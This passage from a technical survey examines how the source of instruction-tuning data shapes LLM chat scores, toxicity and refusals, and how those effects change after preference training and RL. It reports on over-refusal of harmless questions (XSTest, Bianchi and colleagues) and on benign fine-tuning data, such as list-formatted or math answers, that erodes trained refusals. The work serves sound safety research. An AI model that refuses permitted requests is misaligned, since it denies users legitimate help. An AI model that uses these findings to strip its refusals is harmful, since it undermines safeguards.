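| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Most of the model judges chose Markdown considerably more often than two human readers did. The two people, who judged 30 of the pairs, chose it 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it for 73% to 97% of them. Length bias now varies between judges, and one of the five slightly preferred shorter answers. These scores contradict the paper's summary claim that all five prefer concise answers. The samples are small and newer models have since replaced these judges, so the exact figures matter less than the differences between them.

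The survey *Deep Research* (2025) still lists preferences for length and writing style among the main problems with AI judges, but the bias depends on the task. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the judge's scores barely correlated with length (at most 0.15). GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the specially trained models but did not score higher for it. Judges may rely less on length and style when a question has technical content to check.

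### Source differences after length control

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful comparison for judging which effects of data source remain after controlling for length. It reports win rates before and after length control for Llama-3-8B tuned on a range of datasets. To build their own dataset, also called Magpie, Xu, Jiang and colleagues gave a chat model only the opening marker of a user's turn, so that it wrote a plausible request, and then had it answer that request.

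The table shows eight of the datasets, with win rates against Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B. The last column is the average score on seven benchmarks with fixed answers. Evol-Instruct is WizardLM's training data, and OpenHermes 1 is a community mixture.

| Training data | Examples | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Benchmark mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-Instruct method with Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100,000 | 12.7 | 17.9 | – |
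| Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | 15.0 | 20.2 | 62.0 |
| UltraChat | 208,000 | 15.1 | 24.0 | 62.7 |
| OpenHermes 1 | 243,000 | 17.9 | 29.2 | 61.4 |
| ShareGPT | 112,000 | 18.3 | 27.3 | 61.7 |
| Tülu 2 mixture | 326,000 | 18.6 | 24.3 | 62.5 |
| WildChat | 652,000 | 26.6 | 34.9 | 62.3 |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 300,000 | 53.4 | 52.1 | 61.6 |

The large differences remain. Magpie's lead over ShareGPT shrinks from 35 points to 25, and WildChat's lead over ShareGPT stays at about 8, though WildChat also has almost six times as many examples. Smaller differences are less stable. OpenHermes 1 goes from just behind the Tülu 2 mixture to 5 points ahead, but the two end up level when GPT-4 Turbo is the reference model.

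A difference in chat scores that remains after controlling for length may still not reflect a difference in ability. Magpie leads ShareGPT by 25 points in chat, but their benchmark averages are nearly the same. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues found a clearer conflict when they compared Magpie with a Tülu mixture on the same base model. Magpie scored 18.0 on Arena-Hard and the Tülu mixture 4.3, but the Tülu mixture scored higher on tests with known answers, with 25.5 against 23.6 for world knowledge and 43.8 against 36.6 for instruction following.

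The effect of the response author also remains after controlling for length, since the 28-point range that Feuer and Hegde measured with WildChat prompts was length-controlled. Formatting could still explain part of the gap between authors, because the tuned models copied formatting too. Nobody in these experiments tested how much of the gap it explains by removing the formatting from the training responses and repeating the comparison.

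OpenAssistant's 30-point lead over Alpaca with LLaMA 7B may disappear after controlling for answer length. On the later leaderboard, Guanaco 7B, which Dettmers and colleagues trained on OpenAssistant conversations, had a win rate of 2.9%, and Alpaca 7B had 2.6%. Length control left Guanaco at 2.9% and raised Alpaca to 5.9%. These win rates are tiny and the two models also differ in training method, so the results only weakly suggest that OpenAssistant's advantage depended on longer answers.

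These studies give no length-controlled win rate for most of the other 2023 datasets, including FLAN V2, CoT, Dolly and Baize. FLAN V2's score of 3% is probably due more to its one-word responses than to its questions, since FLAN-style questions with full answers by GPT-4 did about as well as ShareGPT in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison.

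## Whether the source determines safety behaviour

Refusing is partly a matter of style. A refusal often opens with a stock phrase and takes only a sentence or two, so a model that copies the headings and lists of whoever wrote its training responses could copy that writer's refusals just as easily. In the 2023 comparison of twelve datasets, toxic output varied even more than chat win rates did.

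The effect of fine-tuning on safety also depends on the starting model. Fine-tuning can teach a base model to refuse harmful requests, but it can make a model that its developer has already trained to refuse less likely to do so, even if the new data contains nothing harmful.

### Toxic output from the twelve datasets

Wang and colleagues tested their tuned LLaMA models on ToxiGen prompts about 14 social groups. The table gives the percentage of toxic outputs.

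| Training data | Where the responses came from | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Code-Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 84.3 | 92.0 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| None (untuned) | – | 85.4 | 82.6 |
| Dolly | Databricks employees | 72.1 | 78.9 |
| SuperNI | Academic tasks | 85.3 | 77.3 |
| Human mixture | People and academic tasks | 51.8 | 76.9 |
| FLAN V2 | Academic tasks | 77.5 | 61.4 |
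| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 63.2 | 58.1 |
| Unnatural Instructions | Davinci-002 | 35.8 | 55.7 |
| CoT | Academic tasks | 63.0 | 43.9 |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 77.2 | 41.2 |
| Open Assistant 1 | Volunteers | 39.2 | 5.2 |
| ShareGPT | Various chatbots | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Human+GPT mixture | All of these kinds | 10.6 | 0.1 |

At 13B, models tuned on Code-Alpaca and Self-Instruct had higher rates than the untuned model. Comparisons with untuned models are loose, however, because the untuned models continued the raw prompt up to the first line break, while the tuned models received it as a request to complete.

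The toxicity rates are less precise than 7,000 independent prompts would make them, because a model's outputs about the same group tend to be alike. The model tuned on Dolly produced toxic text for 1.2% of the prompts about Native Americans at 7B and for 97.2% at 13B. The 7B OpenAssistant model did so for 8.0% of the prompts about Asian people and 95.2% of those about Jewish people. If we treat each group as one observation, that model's overall rate of 39.2% has a standard error of about 6 points, instead of the 0.6 points that 7,000 independent prompts would give. Small gaps between datasets therefore mean little, but the largest are safer to interpret. At 13B, for example, the Alpaca model was more toxic than the ShareGPT model for all 14 groups.

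### Whether refusals come from commercial models

ShareGPT and GPT4-Alpaca contain refusals by commercial chatbots, which may explain the low rates. Replacing Davinci-003's responses with GPT-4's for the same instructions cut the 13B model's rate from 58.1% to 1.2%. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) notes that models trained on ShareGPT inherit some of ChatGPT's guardrails. Vicuna, for example, refuses to explain how to kill someone. The later Tülu 2 mixture, which includes both datasets, also contained stock phrases such as "I am an AI language model and do not". *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) filtered these out before its own safety training so that its models would not learn to contradict themselves when refusing.

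However, copying alone would not make a model less toxic than the one it copied. ChatGPT's own rate on ToxiGen was 27.7% and GPT-4's was 10.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that their models overfitted to refusals and turned down anything even moderately toxic, but they don't report how many outputs were refusals.

Two datasets fit the explanation badly. ChatGPT wrote both sides of the Baize conversations, yet models tuned on them had rates of 77.2% and 41.2%. The 13B model tuned on OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote, had a rate of only 5.2%. Bianchi and colleagues found that Guanaco, the model tuned on OpenAssistant conversations, gave unsafe answers to 24 of 50 malicious instructions, compared with 44 of 50 for a LLaMA model tuned on Alpaca. Guanaco sometimes warned that a request might be illegal and then suggested ways to do it anyway. Bianchi and colleagues infer that OpenAssistant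 contains some safety data. People may have written those refusals, though some volunteers may have pasted in refusals written by a chatbot.

Another explanation is response length. OpenAssistant, ShareGPT and GPT4-Alpaca have by far the longest responses of the twelve datasets. A model trained to reply at length may comment on a hateful passage instead of continuing it, and the classifier would probably count the comment as harmless. Telling this apart from refusal would require either reading the outputs or removing the refusals from the training data and tuning again.

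Mixing datasets does not simply average their ToxiGen rates. OpenAssistant supplies about 43% of the response tokens in the human mixture, but the 13B model tuned on that mixture had a rate of 76.9%, higher than the rates for three of the mixture's four components. The model may have treated ToxiGen prompts as short academic tasks and answered in that style.

The same data also had very different effects on different base models. The table shows the toxicity rates before and after tuning on the human+GPT mixture.

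| Base model | Untuned | Tuned on the mixture |
|---|---:|---:|
| OPT 6.7B | 83.3 | 53.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 82.7 | 56.9 |
| LLaMA 7B | 85.4 | 10.6 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 77.3 | 39.9 |
| LLaMA 13B | 82.6 | 0.1 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 85.7 | 18.7 |
| LLaMA 30B | 85.7 | 3.0 |
| LLaMA 65B | 85.4 | 7.7 |

The untuned models all had toxicity rates between 77% and 86%, so their starting points don't explain the differences after tuning. Tuned on the same mixture, LLaMA-2 had better chat and benchmark scores than LLaMA but a much higher toxicity rate (18.7%, compared with 0.1%). With only one model per combination, chance differences between training runs could account for some of this gap. Even so, one could not have predicted LLaMA-2's rate from LLaMA's.

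### True answers and cautious answers

TruthfulQA scores truth and informativeness separately, which can show whether a source makes a model more accurate or only more cautious. The last column of the table gives the share of informative answers that are also true.

| Model and training data | True | Informative | Both | True among informative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 13B, untuned | 30.8 | 95.1 | 26.2 | 28 |
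| 13B, Dolly | 34.1 | 98.8 | 32.9 | 33 |
| 13B, FLAN V2 | 42.1 | 91.2 | 33.4 | 37 |
| 13B, Alpaca | 39.9 | 99.9 | 39.8 | 40 |
| 13B, Open Assistant 1 | 57.2 | 91.3 | 48.6 | 53 |
| 13B, GPT4-Alpaca | 69.0 | 87.5 | 56.7 | 65 |
| 7B, ShareGPT | 68.5 | 76.4 | 45.3 | 59 |
| 13B, ShareGPT | 68.5 | 91.2 | 60.0 | 66 |
| 30B, ShareGPT | 81.4 | 71.0 | 52.5 | 74 |
| 65B, ShareGPT | 76.6 | 86.8 | 63.5 | 73 |

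These figures come from Wang and colleagues' detailed breakdown, which disagrees with their summary table in three places. The summary swaps the scores of the untuned 7B and 13B models, and it gives the 13B model tuned on SuperNI 26.2 instead of 25.1. If the breakdown's other columns are correct, its score for the untuned 13B model must be the right one. Those columns list 95.1% of answers as informative and 30.8% as true, so at least 95.1 + 30.8 − 100 = 25.9% must be both, which rules out the summary's 23.6%.

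The 30B ShareGPT model gave true answers 81.4% of the time, but 29.0% of its answers were uninformative, and nearly all of those counted as true. These uninformative answers explain why the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 60.0% at 13B to 52.5% at 30B. Among informative answers, accuracy rose from 66% to 74%, though part of that rise may come from the larger model declining the hardest questions.

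Caution doesn't account for all of ShareGPT's advantage. Even if we count every uninformative answer as a failure, the ShareGPT-tuned 30B model scores 52.5%, far above the untuned model's 28.3%.

### A few safety examples in a base model's training data

A developer can also add refusals on purpose, like the 13 in LIMA's training set. Zhou and colleagues found that LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 potentially sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give a celebrity's address, for example, but was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the malicious intent was implicit. Zhou and colleagues don't report results for a version trained without the 13 refusals, so we can't tell how much the refusals contributed to LIMA's safe responses.

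Bianchi and colleagues tested the effect of adding safety examples to the Alpaca data. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers from a model, reworded them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5 write safe responses, mostly refusals. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 ordinary Alpaca examples plus between 0 and 2,000 of these safety examples.

Harmfulness, as scored by a classifier and by OpenAI's moderation tool, began to fall with 100 safety examples. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, or 2% to 5% of the training set, was enough to reduce it substantially. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B followed the same pattern. Adding safety examples did not measurably lower chat quality. On 300 AlpacaEval prompts, the win rate was 30.2% with no safety examples, 34.2% with 500 and 33.0% with 2,000.

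This is stronger evidence than the ToxiGen comparison, because the base model and the ordinary data stay the same. It also makes inherited refusals a more plausible explanation for ShareGPT's low rate, since a few refusals in every hundred conversations might be enough to produce it.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. Bianchi and colleagues compared training on the original questions, such as how to break into a house, with training on reworded versions, such as a request to write a guide to breaking into a house. The model complied with harmful instructions more often after training on the original questions. GPT-3.5 wrote the training responses in both cases.

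### When caution becomes over-refusal

A model can score as safer on these tests by refusing too much. *XSTest* measures excessive refusal with 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" and "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" It also includes 200 harmful questions, so that a model can't do well by answering everything.

Bianchi and colleagues tested for exaggerated caution with 50 harmless questions. A model trained with 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of its training set, was too cautious on more than half of the questions. The problem grew as they added more safety data. They speculate that the training set had too few harmless requests with alarming words in them to teach the model when not to refuse.

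In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested three well-known models of the time and read every response themselves. In a partial refusal, the model both refuses and answers. A system prompt is text a developer places before the user's message.

| Model | Full refusals of harmless questions | Partial refusals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-70B-chat, original system prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat, no system prompt | 14.0 | 15.6 |
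| Mistral-7B-Instruct, no system prompt | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, safety system prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 |

Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to oversensitivity to particular words. The Llama model, for instance, declined to explain how to kill someone in a video game. Mistral's low rate of over-refusal is not a sign of good judgement, because without a safety prompt it also complied with the most harmful questions, whereas GPT-4 refused all but one of them. Changing the system prompt alone shifted Llama's rate of full refusal by 24 points, so a test of training data has to use the same system prompt for every model.

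Recent work varies the form of refusals as well as the number of safety examples. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) uses 1,800 Alpaca examples and 200 safety examples, almost the same proportion that led to so much over-refusal in Bianchi and colleagues' work. Its refusals include a rationale, and a comparison set omits the rationale for the same requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also examines how the structure of safety responses affects false refusals. Its main experiments use base models because companies don't disclose the safety data used to train their instruction-tuned versions.

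### What toxicity scores leave out

ToxiGen covers only hateful language, so a polite guide to committing fraud would pass. Wang and colleagues did not test their models on requests for help with crime or for dangerous advice, and they did not measure over-refusal. The low scores of models tuned on ShareGPT and GPT4-Alpaca therefore don't show that these models handle such requests safely, or that they still answer harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

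Even within hate speech, toxicity and compliance can diverge. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and gave them 440 unsafe instructions in 44 categories. Both models complied more often after tuning. For the hate speech instructions, the researchers also measured how toxic the compliant answers were. Mistral's answers became more toxic on average and more variable, while Llama's average hardly changed. In one case, Llama technically fulfilled a hateful request with an essentially harmless text, which would fail a compliance test but pass a toxicity test.

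The wording of a request can also hide unsafe behaviour. When Bianchi and colleagues asked the Alpaca model whether it agreed with a prejudiced claim, it usually gave a safe answer, but when they told it to write an argument for the same claim, it complied. A test that only asked for the model's opinions would have missed that it writes propaganda on request.

### Training a model that already refuses

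Many developers start from a chat model and tune it further. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how doing this with ordinary data affects safety. They removed safety-related examples from Alpaca and Dolly, then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over each dataset. GPT-4 rated the responses to 330 harmful instructions from 1 to 5. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, repeated the test on the Llama model with 520 instructions and GPT-3.5 as the judge, averaging over five runs. The table gives the percentage of responses with the worst rating.

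| Model and study | Before Alpaca | After Alpaca | Before Dolly | After Dolly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi and colleagues | 5.5 | 31.8 | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qi and colleagues | 0.3 | 16.1 | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, He and colleagues | 0.0 | 34.6 | 0.0 | 44.8 |

Fine-tuning on either Alpaca or Dolly clearly weakened safety, but the studies disagree about which did more damage. Qi and colleagues found a larger loss with Alpaca, which also involved over three times as much training as Dolly. He and colleagues found a larger loss with Dolly, but their five runs varied so much that the gap between the datasets is less than two standard errors. The two studies also used different test questions and judges.

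The direction of Alpaca's apparent effect on safety depends on the starting model. Tuning the base model LLaMA 13B on Alpaca lowered toxic output from 82.6% to 58.1%, while tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on it raised harmful responses from almost none to 16% or more. The two tests measure different things, but the contrast makes sense because a base model has no trained refusals to lose.

Adding safety examples only partly prevented the loss of safety. After training on Alpaca mixed with 250, 500 or 1,000 of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 21.8%, 19.7% or 22.1%, respectively. All three are well below the 31.8% without safety examples, but still about four times the original 5.5%. Qi and colleagues point out that OpenAI had aligned the model with preference training, which training on a few example refusals may not replace.

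The "Instruct" label does not reliably indicate how often a model refuses harmful requests before further training. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of harmful requests as released, so further training had few refusals to remove.

Fraser and colleagues used 14,624 examples from each of Alpaca and Dolly, and trained each model on each dataset five times. Harmful compliance rose in every case, but the amount varied between runs. After four passes over Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% to 82% of the unsafe instructions, depending only on the random seed and the sampling of answers. With only one run per dataset, a difference of a few points between two datasets could easily be chance.

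Fraser and colleagues also had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in both datasets and trained it on its own answers. Compliance rose far less than with the original answers, and after one pass over the Dolly questions it was lower than before training. This suggests that unfamiliar responses cause most of the change, rather than the questions or training itself. But although they describe their models as instruction-tuned, they link to the base versions, so some of the rise in compliance may come from models learning to follow instructions at all.

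### Which harmless examples weaken refusals

He and colleagues found that the format of the examples makes a large difference to safety. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave fully harmful responses to 13.0% of the test instructions. The figure was 39.4% after training on 100 requests for lists, 56.3% after 100 mathematical questions, and 41.0% after a random sample from GSM8K.

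A more direct test kept the random examples and only rewrote their responses as lists, and the rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. The instructions and basic content stayed the same, so neither the instruction source nor the subject matter can explain the increase. He and colleagues conjecture that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a response, and that training on answers that open differently makes the usual apology less likely.

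If this is right, then for a model that already refuses harmful requests, how a dataset's responses begin may matter more than who wrote it. It would also mean that training on a mathematics dataset makes a model less safe even though the content is harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama-2 and Mistral models became less safe after training on mathematics, programming and sentiment classification. It treats this as forgetting and tries to prevent it with methods designed to preserve old skills.

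*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples pass filters for toxic content and can still weaken refusals. Choosing examples by their expected effect on the model works better than filtering for toxicity. When He and colleagues trained on the 100 GSM8K examples that their method ranked as least risky, harmful responses fell to 19.4%, less than half the rate for random examples, while mathematics accuracy was 19.2%, compared with 21.0%.

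The newer studies mostly reuse Alpaca and Dolly, and none repeats the comparison of all twelve sources on a newer base model. *DataShield* (2026) extends the results for these two datasets to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Training on random samples still made the models less safe, but they became safer than before when trained on the 1,000 examples that DataShield's scoring method rated least risky.

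## Whether the source still matters after preference training and reinforcement learning

Most of the source comparisons so far stop at instruction tuning, but developers usually train the assistants they release further. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instruction tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the common practice when a reliable reward model is available. If later training removes a dataset's advantage, developers who follow this practice gain little from choosing that dataset.

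Suppose we tune one base model on datasets *A* and *B*, then put both models through the same later training. We can divide the gap between their scores at the end by the gap at the start:

$$
\rho = \frac{S_{\text{end}}(A) - S_{\text{end}}(B)}{S_{\text{start}}(A) - S_{\text{start}}(B)}
$$

A $\rho$ of 0 means later training has erased the difference, and a $\rho$ of 1 means the difference is unchanged. A value above 1 means the difference has grown, and a negative value means the order has reversed.

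### How later training builds on the instruction-tuned model

Preference training uses judgements of which of two responses to a prompt is better. In the older approach, developers train a reward model to predict these judgements. They then use a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) to maximize

$$
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_0(y \mid x)\right),
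$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response *y* to prompt *x*, and $p_0$ is the instruction-tuned model. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's response probabilities move away from those of $p_0$. It therefore tends to preserve whatever the instruction data taught.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, its loss is

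$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right).
$$

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If *β* is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. The loss depends only on changes relative to the starting model, so doubling a probability from one in a million to two in a million lowers it as much as doubling it from 10% to 20%. A model can therefore reach a low loss and still rarely answer in the preferred way.

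A third method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards the model only when a program confirms that its answer is correct. The model has no example responses to imitate at this stage, so it can improve only on problems it already solves at least occasionally, and instruction data can affect which problems those are.

### AlpacaFarm

AlpacaFarm compares training methods and amounts of data, but not instruction sources. Its training instructions all come from Alpaca, although its test prompts come from five collections. Dubois and colleagues tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 Alpaca examples and had this model write pairs of responses to another 10,000 Alpaca instructions. Judges chose the better response in each pair. PPO also used another 20,000 Alpaca instructions without responses.

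Dubois and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether language models could replace the human judges in such research. They built 13 simulated annotators by varying the model, the prompt and the examples in it. These agreed with the majority vote of three crowd workers about as often as another crowd worker did (65% against 66%). Guessing would give 50%, so both people and models were inconsistent judges of these pairs.

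Dubois and colleagues also randomly reversed 25% of the simulated choices used for training. With human judgements, pushing the reward model's score too high eventually lowered the win rate. The simulation did not reproduce this drop without the random reversals.

The simulated win rates of 11 systems on the public test prompts correlated with their win rates on 200 instructions from the Alpaca demo ($r^2$ = 0.97). But the systems ranged from untuned LLaMA to GPT-4, so the correlation doesn't show that the test prompts preserve small differences between similar models.

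The table gives win rates against Davinci-003. For the last three methods, the two columns show results for separate systems, one built and judged with simulated feedback and the other built and judged with human feedback.

| Method | Simulated judges | Human judges |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLaMA 7B, untuned | 11.3 | 6.5 |
| Instruction tuning, 10,000 examples | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Instruction tuning, 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
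| Further tuning on the preferred responses | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Best of 1,024 responses, chosen by the reward model | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |

The simulated judges preferred the model tuned on 52,000 examples, while people preferred the one tuned on 10,000. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so both differences could be due to chance. Either way, the extra 42,000 examples added little. Zhou and colleagues had likewise found that extra Stack Exchange answers added little.

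PPO raised the human win rate by almost 11 points, or about 4.5 standard errors. Its instructions were also in the 52,000-example set, so the gain came from the preference judgements and the way PPO used them, not from a new instruction source. Training the model only to imitate the preferred responses did not help.

The source of the preference choices used for training also mattered. When people judged the final models, the model trained with PPO on human choices won 55% of comparisons. The model trained on choices by a single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and the one trained on the deliberately noisy simulated choices won 43%, about the same as the starting model.

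Part of PPO's gain may come from length, because both sets of judges favoured longer responses. The average response grew from 278 characters to 637. (The paper gives the second figure in tokens, but it is probably in characters, since responses were limited to 300 tokens.) When asked for five common causes of stress, the starting model only listed them, while the PPO model explained each one.

PPO training helped Alpaca more than five times as much instruction data did. This doesn't show that sources are interchangeable, because a model tuned on FLAN V2 might have ended up far behind after the same PPO training, or might have caught up.

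### Scores at each stage of Tülu 3

Later recipes use more varied data. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores after instruction tuning, after a variant of DPO, and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL in the table). The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, and higher safety scores are better.

| Benchmark | 8B, tuned | 8B, DPO | 8B, RL | 70B, tuned | 70B, DPO | 70B, RL |
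|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Safety, six tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Mean of 12 scores | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |

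Preference training raised the chat win rate by 21 points at 8B and 23 at 70B. This is close to the 28-point range Feuer and Hegde found between response authors, so later training could plausibly hide the effect of a poor choice of author. But safety scores fell by 5 to 6 points, and the final stage did not restore them. A developer who chose instruction data because models tuned on it scored well on safety might therefore end up with a less safe model than expected.

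Lambert and colleagues drew the prompts for every stage from one large pool, so the choice of source also carries into the later stages. WildChat supplies 11% of the instruction-tuning prompts and 24% of the preference prompts, while FLAN's share falls from 10% to 3%. The instruction-tuned model generated some of the candidate responses, so the effects of its training data could carry over into the preference data.

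### Two sets of responses in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), a later project from the same institute, offers a rough comparison of two kinds of instruction data. Its developers made two assistants from each base model. The Think models' instruction data contains long reasoning, mostly written by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models' data has many of the same prompt sources but no written-out reasoning. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The table shows the 7B models.

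| Benchmark | Think, tuned | Instruct, tuned | Gap | Think, final | Instruct, final | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH | 94.4 | 65.1 | 29.3 | 95.1 | 87.3 | 7.8 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 69.6 | 6.7 | 62.9 | 71.6 | 44.3 | 27.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 67.8 | 20.0 | 47.8 | 75.2 | 29.5 | 45.7 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 67.1 | 7.8 | 77.8 | 69.1 | 8.7 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 81.7 | −3.8 | 88.2 | 85.6 | 2.6 |
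| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 21.8 | 22.1 | 52.1 | 40.9 | 11.2 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 89.5 | −23.7 | 70.7 | 87.6 | −16.9 |

The gap shrank by more than half in competition mathematics and by about half in chat. It barely changed in programming and on MMLU, and the order reversed on IFEval. These changes are imperfect estimates of $\rho$ because the two assistants also differed in preference data and response length limits. MATH scores near 95% also leave little room for the Think model to stay ahead.

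The amount of later training also matters. At 32B, the Think model scored 27 points below the Instruct model on safety after instruction tuning. Its safety score was 68.8 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and rose to 83.6 after 2,300 steps, within 6 points of the final Instruct model, although the reinforcement learning data has no separate safety category.

Developers made the Instruct models by giving the Think models a second round of instruction tuning, after which the 7B model's competition score fell from 69.6 to 6.7. Later training brought the score back to 44.3, so much of the ability may have survived unused. In a test with an intermediate version, starting from the Think model instead of the base model raised the average of ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. Mathematics and programming scores each rose by about 4 points on average, while chat scores did not rise. The model's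 answers stayed short, so the reasoning data had left some skill that lasted after the model stopped writing in the style of that data. But the model had also received much more training, which could explain some of the gain.

### Different starting points for the same reinforcement learning

*Olmo 3* also reports results from 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7B Think model, with and without DPO first. Across ten benchmarks, DPO gave an advantage of 2.6 points before reinforcement learning and 2.2 points after, so $\rho$ is about 0.85. The advantage lasted in chat, which reinforcement learning did not improve, but disappeared on a mathematics test that reinforcement learning directly targeted. This comparison varies the use of DPO rather than the instruction source, but if sources behave the same way, their effects on chat style should outlast their effects on mathematics. The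 scores come from single runs.

Another result from the project shows that a model whose responses work poorly for instruction tuning can still supply useful ones for preference training, which complicates the view that the response author matters most. Further instruction tuning on responses by Qwen3-32B lowered the Think model's average from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO that paired Qwen3-32B's responses with much worse ones from Qwen3-0.6B raised it to 72.9.

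Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether the best model after instruction tuning is also the best after reinforcement learning. They tuned Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct on the shortest, the longest or random examples from one mathematical reasoning dataset, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. The shortest examples raised scores faster than random ones during instruction tuning, but the model tuned on them was significantly worse after reinforcement learning.

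The outcome also depended on the model. With more instruction data, Mistral's scores rose both before and after reinforcement learning. Qwen3's scores rose before it, but its final scores stayed the same. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score after instruction tuning explained 43% of the variation in final scores.

A lower-scoring model can be the better starting point if it sometimes solves a wider range of problems. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

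$$
1-(1-p)^k.
$$

Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem 40% of the time. The first has the higher score on a single attempt, 50% against 40%. With 64 attempts per problem, the first still solves only half, but the second solves practically all. Reinforcement learning can reward the second model's occasional successes on every problem. Kang and colleagues found that success over many attempts, along with the loss on unseen reasoning examples, predicted the result after reinforcement learning much better than the single-attempt score did.

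Their experiments cover only mathematics, and they vary the examples within a collection instead of comparing, say, forum answers with users' chats. Two other papers vary the method of instruction tuning. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the method in *PriFT* (2026) led to a score of 47.65 after reinforcement learning, about 5 points above the best alternative. A model tuned with the method in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) started more slowly than one tuned in the standard way but eventually overtook it. These results make it likely that the source matters too, but they don't test it.

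### WildChat and Alpaca before and after preference training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) come closest to the missing comparison in *Value Drifts*, though they measure expressed values instead of quality. They tuned Llama-3 and Qwen3 base models on either WildChat or Alpaca. Each model then answered 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

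On immigration, tuning the 3B Llama model on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers by 38 points, while tuning it on Alpaca raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15. These shifts match the stances in the data, where 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals, which Bhatia and colleagues trace to GPT-3.5.

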